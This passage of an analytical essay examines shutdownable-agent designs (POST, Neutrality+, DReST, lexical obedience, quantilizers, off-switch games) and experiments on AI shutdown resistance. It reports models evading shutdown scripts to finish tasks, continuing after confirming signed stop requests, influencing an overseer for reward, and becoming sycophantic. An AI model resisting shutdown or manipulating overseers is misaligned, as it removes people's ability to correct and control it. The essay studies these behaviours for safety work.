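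Moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences reduces total squared error, but the gain may be small, and a penalty for incoherence doesn't ensure that training takes this path. Suppose a model has credence 0.9 in a true statement and 0.3 in its negation, for a total error of 0.10. The nearest coherent credences, 0.8 and 0.2, have an error of 0.08. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an error of 0.50, but they are also coherent, so the penalty is zero for both pairs.

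Uniform answers can also satisfy the other two penalties. A shopper that always spends its whole budget on the first good has a perfect cost-efficiency index. An investor that always buys the same payoff for every state passes the third test, whatever the prices. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining consistency with a reward for helpful and specific answers, or limiting how much training can change the model. A low penalty isn't reassuring by itself. Before this training, Dragonevskiy's 7B model had almost no incoherence within a single question format, but it was nearly certain of most of its answers, including those about fictional objects.

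The penalties also don't favour good aims over bad ones. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's behaviour match the rules it states. If a model says it refuses certain requests but then complies, training can either make the model refuse or change the stated rule to allow them. Both remove the inconsistency, but only one may be safe. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users regardless of the truth. Developers therefore need another training signal for the aims, and should be wary of making a model more consistent before checking those aims.

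They also have to decide which answers should agree. Andrews suggests applying the penalties within a single role, but that only partly settles the question. Rewording a question shouldn't change a forecast, but a user's remark might contain evidence that should change it. Penalizing every difference would teach the model to ignore such evidence, while treating every conversation as a new role would leave contradictions between conversations unpenalized.

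Finally, a penalty can remove departures from the axioms that a designer wants to keep. The third test penalizes some agents that prefer known risks to unknown ones, although Andrews notes that tests exist for weaker axioms that allow this. The budget test can penalize preferential gaps. Suppose an agent has two utility functions. The first is maximized by spending 80% of any budget on the first good, and the second by spending 80% on the second good. If the agent follows the second function at prices of $1 and $2, it buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second. If it follows the first function at prices of $2 and $1, it buys 4 and 2. These are the contradictory purchases with an index of 0.8, so training on the penalty would push the agent to remove the gap.

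## Designing agents that depart from the axioms

Some designers want to create the kind of gap that such a penalty would remove, because an agent with no preference about how long it keeps running has less reason to stop people from shutting it down. This differs from violating an axiom for lack of computing power. The greedy algorithm breaks continuity because an exact search takes too long, and Icard's driver randomizes because its memory is limited. With enough time and memory, neither would need to. A designer who gives up an axiom for safety wants the agent to keep violating it however capable it becomes, and so has to work out what would preserve the violation as well as what its disadvantages are.

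### The shutdown problem

In 2024 Thornley defined the shutdown problem as that of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, presents it as a choice between three acts. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if the button stays unpressed and 3 if someone presses it:

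| Act | Chance that the button gets pressed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 9.3 |
| Leave | 50% | 6.5 |
| Press | 90% | 3.7 |

This agent interferes with the button to protect its goals. If the two utilities were reversed, it would press the button itself.

Thornley proved a similar result without assuming all of expected utility theory. He assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is on offer. He also assumes that it prefers higher chances of better lotteries and doesn't mind shifts of probability between lotteries it is indifferent between. The agent must also predict its own later choices, and care about tampering with the button only for its effects. Such an agent always chooses to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers its prospects with the button unpressed, and always chooses to cause the press if it has the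 opposite preference.

So the agent should have no preference either way. Thornley (2025) explains in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that if the agent's preferences are complete, this requires exact indifference, which any slight improvement to one prospect would end. A useful agent has to respond to many such improvements, so it will rarely be exactly indifferent. If it instead has a preferential gap between the prospects, it can still lack a preference after one of them improves slightly.

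### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible course of the agent's operation, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. A POST agent might prefer making five paperclips to making four before a shutdown at step 3. But it has no preference between a trajectory that ends at step 3 and one that ends at step 4, however many paperclips each contains. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so the agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

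This seems to imply that the agent will resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between trajectories that are sure to happen. It should give every possible trajectory length some probability whatever it does, even if early shutdown is 1% likely when it resists and 99% likely when it allows shutdown. Its choices are therefore between lotteries that cover the same lengths with different probabilities.

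A further condition says that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make some of them more likely. For example, if a spinning wheel decides which flavour of free ice cream you get, and you have no preference between the flavours, you have no reason to bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Applied to trajectories, the condition implies what Thornley calls Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths. More precisely, if one lottery is at least as good as another given each length, and better given some length, the agent always chooses the first.

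Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can spend resources on resisting shutdown:

| Act | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent would allow it. This is because, for any given shutdown time, the agent makes one more paperclip by allowing shutdown than by resisting. So the proposal might help even if training has given the agent the wrong goal.

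Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, by assuming that the agent satisfies all four axioms within each length, along with transitivity and a weak form of independence for lotteries that mix lengths. The agent then chooses X over Y whenever

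Σ uₗ(X) > Σ uₗ(Y)

where uₗ(X) is the expected utility of X given length l, and the sums run over all possible lengths. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. With dollars as utility, taking $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. (By rescaling the utilities for each length, a designer can make the agent act as if early shutdown were unlikely.) It behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes, though its actual beliefs can be accurate.

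### What neutrality costs

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has complete preferences over the choices it meets in the real world, since all of those cover the same lengths. Its gaps matter only because they make it ignore the probabilities of the lengths. But this agent violates independence. (Thornley also expects competent agents to satisfy Negative Dominance, which Lederman showed to conflict with independence when preferences have gaps.) The last two rows of this table mix X and Y equally with a third lottery, Z, which always yields 1 and a late shutdown:

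| Lottery | Chance of late shutdown | Average utility if early | Average utility if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 1 | 6 |
| Y | 80% | 1 | 5 |
| Half X, half Z | 60% | 1 | 1.83 |
| Half Y, half Z | 90% | 1 | 2.78 |

The agent prefers X to Y but prefers a mixture of Y and Z to the same mixture of X and Z. If a coin toss will decide whether it gets Z or a choice between X and Y, it would like to commit itself to Y beforehand. It might, for example, build a robot that will resist shutdown, even though the agent itself would not resist when the time came. Thornley expects such commitments to use up resources, which would count against them at every trajectory length. But in this example the agent would sacrifice up to about 0.47 units of utility to make one, so the defence works only if commitments would reduce its utility by more than that or people notice them.

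Neutral agents are also reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now by honest work or $2 by theft. It earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step, which has a 99% chance after work and a 1% chance after theft. Work earns $100 on average and theft earns $3, but a neutral agent steals because theft yields $1 more whether or not the agent is still running then. Thornley replies that people could then shut the agent down and retrain it to value honesty. This helps only if someone catches the theft and the damage can be undone.

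Finally, a neutral agent can resist shutdown if it treats surviving a struggle as evidence of its power. If resisting and surviving would lead it to expect ten paperclips instead of three, resisting can score higher. Thornley argues that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only feebly. In one example, resisting raises its chance of survival from 10% to 10.01%.

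### Training for neutrality

The training method is a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). An agent goes through a series of runs in the same environment, such as a small grid with coins and a button that delays shutdown. In run number i, its reward for collecting coins worth c is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent chose this run's length earlier in the series, and k is the number of available lengths. The largest total the agent could have collected in a run of that length is m, so a longer run earns no extra reward just for containing more coins. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first four runs. In the fifth run, choosing the long one again multiplies the reward by 0.81, while choosing the short one multiplies it by 1.23. The agent can't alternate because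 it can't remember its earlier runs, so its best policy is to choose each length with probability 1/2 and then collect as much as possible. The method thus relies on limited memory to teach the agent to randomize, and the designer hopes it will keep randomizing when it has more memory.

Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried this on simple agents in gridworlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with new designs. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice between run lengths, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths equally often. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, and agents with DReST scored about 0.75. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available in runs of their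 chosen length, compared with 64% to 67% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomizing kept the agents from overfitting the training grids.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two language models. The models were trained on 2,048 task descriptions, each with a better and a worse result for both a short and a long run. The researchers then tested whether the models would accept lower scores to delay shutdown, a choice the training had not included. In one test question, a speech would score 4 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, and the chance of late shutdown was 40%. The model could raise this chance to 70%, but the scores would fall to 3 and 8. This would raise the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would refuse.

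| Model | Probability of choosing the longer run | Mean probability of paying for delay | Share of questions where paying is the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.995 | 0.620 | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 0.487 | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 0.789 | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 0.502 | 0.227 | 0.0% |

This is encouraging, because the models learned to choose lengths at random and also became less willing to pay for delay. Llama's probability of paying moved away from 0.5, whereas a general increase in randomness would have moved it towards 0.5. But Neutrality requires never paying, and a Qwen model that sampled its answers would still pay about 30% of the time. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at both lengths. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to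 gain a higher reward. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%, close to the 50% expected if it had learned to choose at random.

These tests don't show whether the gap would last. Later training seems a greater threat to it than exploitation, which an agent can avoid without filling its gaps. If an agent can observe everything relevant to a task, at least one optimal policy never randomizes. Further training with an ordinary reward could therefore turn random choices between run lengths into fixed ones, and penalties for incoherence might do the same. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggests using DReST in the environments where companies would train agents anyway. This would reduce the risk, as long as no later stage of training rewarded longer runs.

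### Putting shutdown instructions first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving up continuity instead. If the utility of obeying a shutdown instruction is added to the utility of the task, a valuable enough task can outweigh obedience. The paper therefore gives obedience lexical priority, so the agent compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties.

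An agent that gives absolute priority to not evading shutdown violates continuity, because no amount of finished work can make up for even a tiny added chance of evasion. The greedy algorithm violates continuity in the same way, by giving absolute priority to earlier decisions.

A strict priority for obedience over the task is hard to use under uncertainty. Almost every act has some chance of accidentally causing disobedience, and these chances will rarely be exactly equal. The agent would then give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of disobedience by one in a billion. A program also can't always confirm that two chances are equal, so it may never get to compare acts by how well they do the task.

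A large finite penalty might achieve most of the same aim without violating any axiom. If the task is worth at most 1 and the penalty for evading shutdown is 1,000,000, the agent will never accept more than a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of evasion for the sake of the task. Neither method is enough if the agent can stop people from giving the shutdown instruction, because it then has no instruction to disobey. The first comparison therefore has to cover interference with the button too.

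### Sampling from the better actions

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 to address the danger that the action with the highest utility is one where the utility function is badly wrong. The designer chooses a fraction q and a base distribution over actions, such as those a competent person might take. The agent ranks actions by expected utility and draws at random from the best fraction q of that distribution. With q = 1%, this is like collecting many human plans and picking one at random from the best 1%.

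A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of sampling directly from the base distribution, even if the utility function ignores the harm. If one in a million human plans is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a disastrous plan each time it chooses. A maximizer picks a disastrous plan every time if its utility function mistakenly ranks that plan highest.

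The guarantee weakens over many choices. If the risk is one in 10,000 per choice, it rises to about 63% over 10,000 independent choices. A smaller q gives better results by the agent's utility function but a weaker guarantee. The guarantee offers little protection if the base distribution is dangerous.

As with the greedy algorithm, whether a quantilizer violates the axioms depends on whether its preferences are defined by its judgments or its choices. It can rank every lottery by expected utility, but it often takes an action it ranks below another. Unlike a satisficer, it does so even when finding the best action would take no extra time.

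### The case for keeping the axioms

An agent with an explicit utility function and explicit credences is easier to correct. Engineers can read the delivery planner's estimate of a traffic jam and change it, and they could do the same with its goal. This is a strong reason to build agents with explicit objectives where possible, but a weaker reason to insist on the axioms. A trained network can satisfy the axioms without containing a readable objective, and a designer could write down a lexical ranking or a separate utility function for each length just as explicitly.

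Expected utility maximizers are also easier to predict in some respects. They rank a given set of prospects the same way whatever else is on offer and whatever they chose before, whereas an agent that protects gaps in its preferences may have to consider the options it turned down. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) examines what can be predicted about an agent whose final goals are unknown. Power helps with a wide range of goals, so the prediction that such an agent will seek it is partly true. But Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other widely useful goal ranks all the options an agent might face. The prediction is more reliable when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. This predictability is uncomfortable for a designer, because power-seeking is the behaviour that Thornley's proposal is meant to prevent.

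The best argument for keeping the axioms is that an expected utility maximizer may accept correction if it is uncertain what people want. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, a robot can act, do nothing, or let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's utility function is the same as the human's, but the robot is uncertain what that function is. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to an action being worth 10 to the human and a 30% probability to its being worth −10. Acting has an expected utility of 4 and doing nothing has 0. If the human knows which case holds and chooses well, deferring has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human will stop only the harmful action. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch working, even though its preferences are complete.

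Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two reasons why such a robot might still not defer. First, it might not value learning. An expected utility maximizer that will update by Bayes' rule never expects to lose by learning something for free, but agents that violate independence sometimes do. This objection partly supports the axioms, because it shows that deference can depend on them. Second, the robot may not be certain to learn what the human prefers, which is a problem even for a perfect expected utility maximizer.

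In the example, if the human makes the wrong decision with probability e whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 7 − 10e, which exceeds the value of acting, 4, only if e is below 30%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10e, so it defers only if e is below 5%. The robot becomes harder to correct as it grows more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

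Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot always stays under supervision if the human is rational. If the human is only boundedly rational, the robot must explicitly represent its uncertainty about the human's utility, and even that may not be enough to keep it under supervision. They also point out that people choosing between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions. A robot that assumes complete preferences will misclassify this variation as error and become less likely to defer. A designer who keeps completeness for the robot may still have to drop it from the robot's model of people.

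### Was the problem well posed?

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, yet drop it when told to. An agent asked to shut down learns that continuing may be harmful. If it cares about people's wishes, it won't be indifferent to whether it tampers with the button after the request, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

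This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a prediction about all capable agents. It is a weaker objection to Thornley's proposal, which is meant as a safeguard in case training fails to make the agent care about such requests. An agent that wants only paperclips learns from the request that people dislike its plans, but this gives it no reason to stop. Thorstad answers that imperfect alignment is far from the complete unconcern that would make an agent ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe, and that nobody has shown such unconcern to be likely.

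Experiments on current models have not settled this. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models avoided a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of cases to finish a set of maths problems. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

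In a larger experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software tasks and let models check whether a request carried a trusted operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any model on one set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Without signatures, Qwen's rate on that set rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 on the same tasks rose from 0% to 23%.

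Some of this resistance is reasonable caution about unauthorized requests. When the researchers hid unauthorized shutdown requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 stopped in one. But doubt about authority doesn't explain all of the resistance. In the tests based on real developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature, and some models gave finishing the task as their reason. The results support Thorstad's view that clear requests prevent most resistance, but they also show that some models will continue a task after confirming that a request to stop is genuine. None of the tests involved stopping a catastrophe, where an agent might behave better or worse.

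Thorstad's other objection is that neutrality imposes a high "safety tax" on performance. Suppose a short run yields 2 coins and a long one yields 100. An agent that chooses between the lengths at random collects 51 on average, although it could have collected 100 every time. The usefulness scores from the training experiments don't address this objection, because they compare an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length, and by that measure this agent's score is perfect. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

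The tax should be smaller outside such grids, where an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ doesn't choose at random and can still invest for the future. It can also take care to avoid accidents, since a robot disabled by a car has not received a shutdown signal. But it won't give up anything to avoid giving people a reason to shut it down, as the example of theft shows. That may matter little for a program that runs for an hour on a task its user can restart, but it could matter a great deal for one that manages a company's money for years, unless its other preferences already rule out most of the conduct that would lead people to shut it down.
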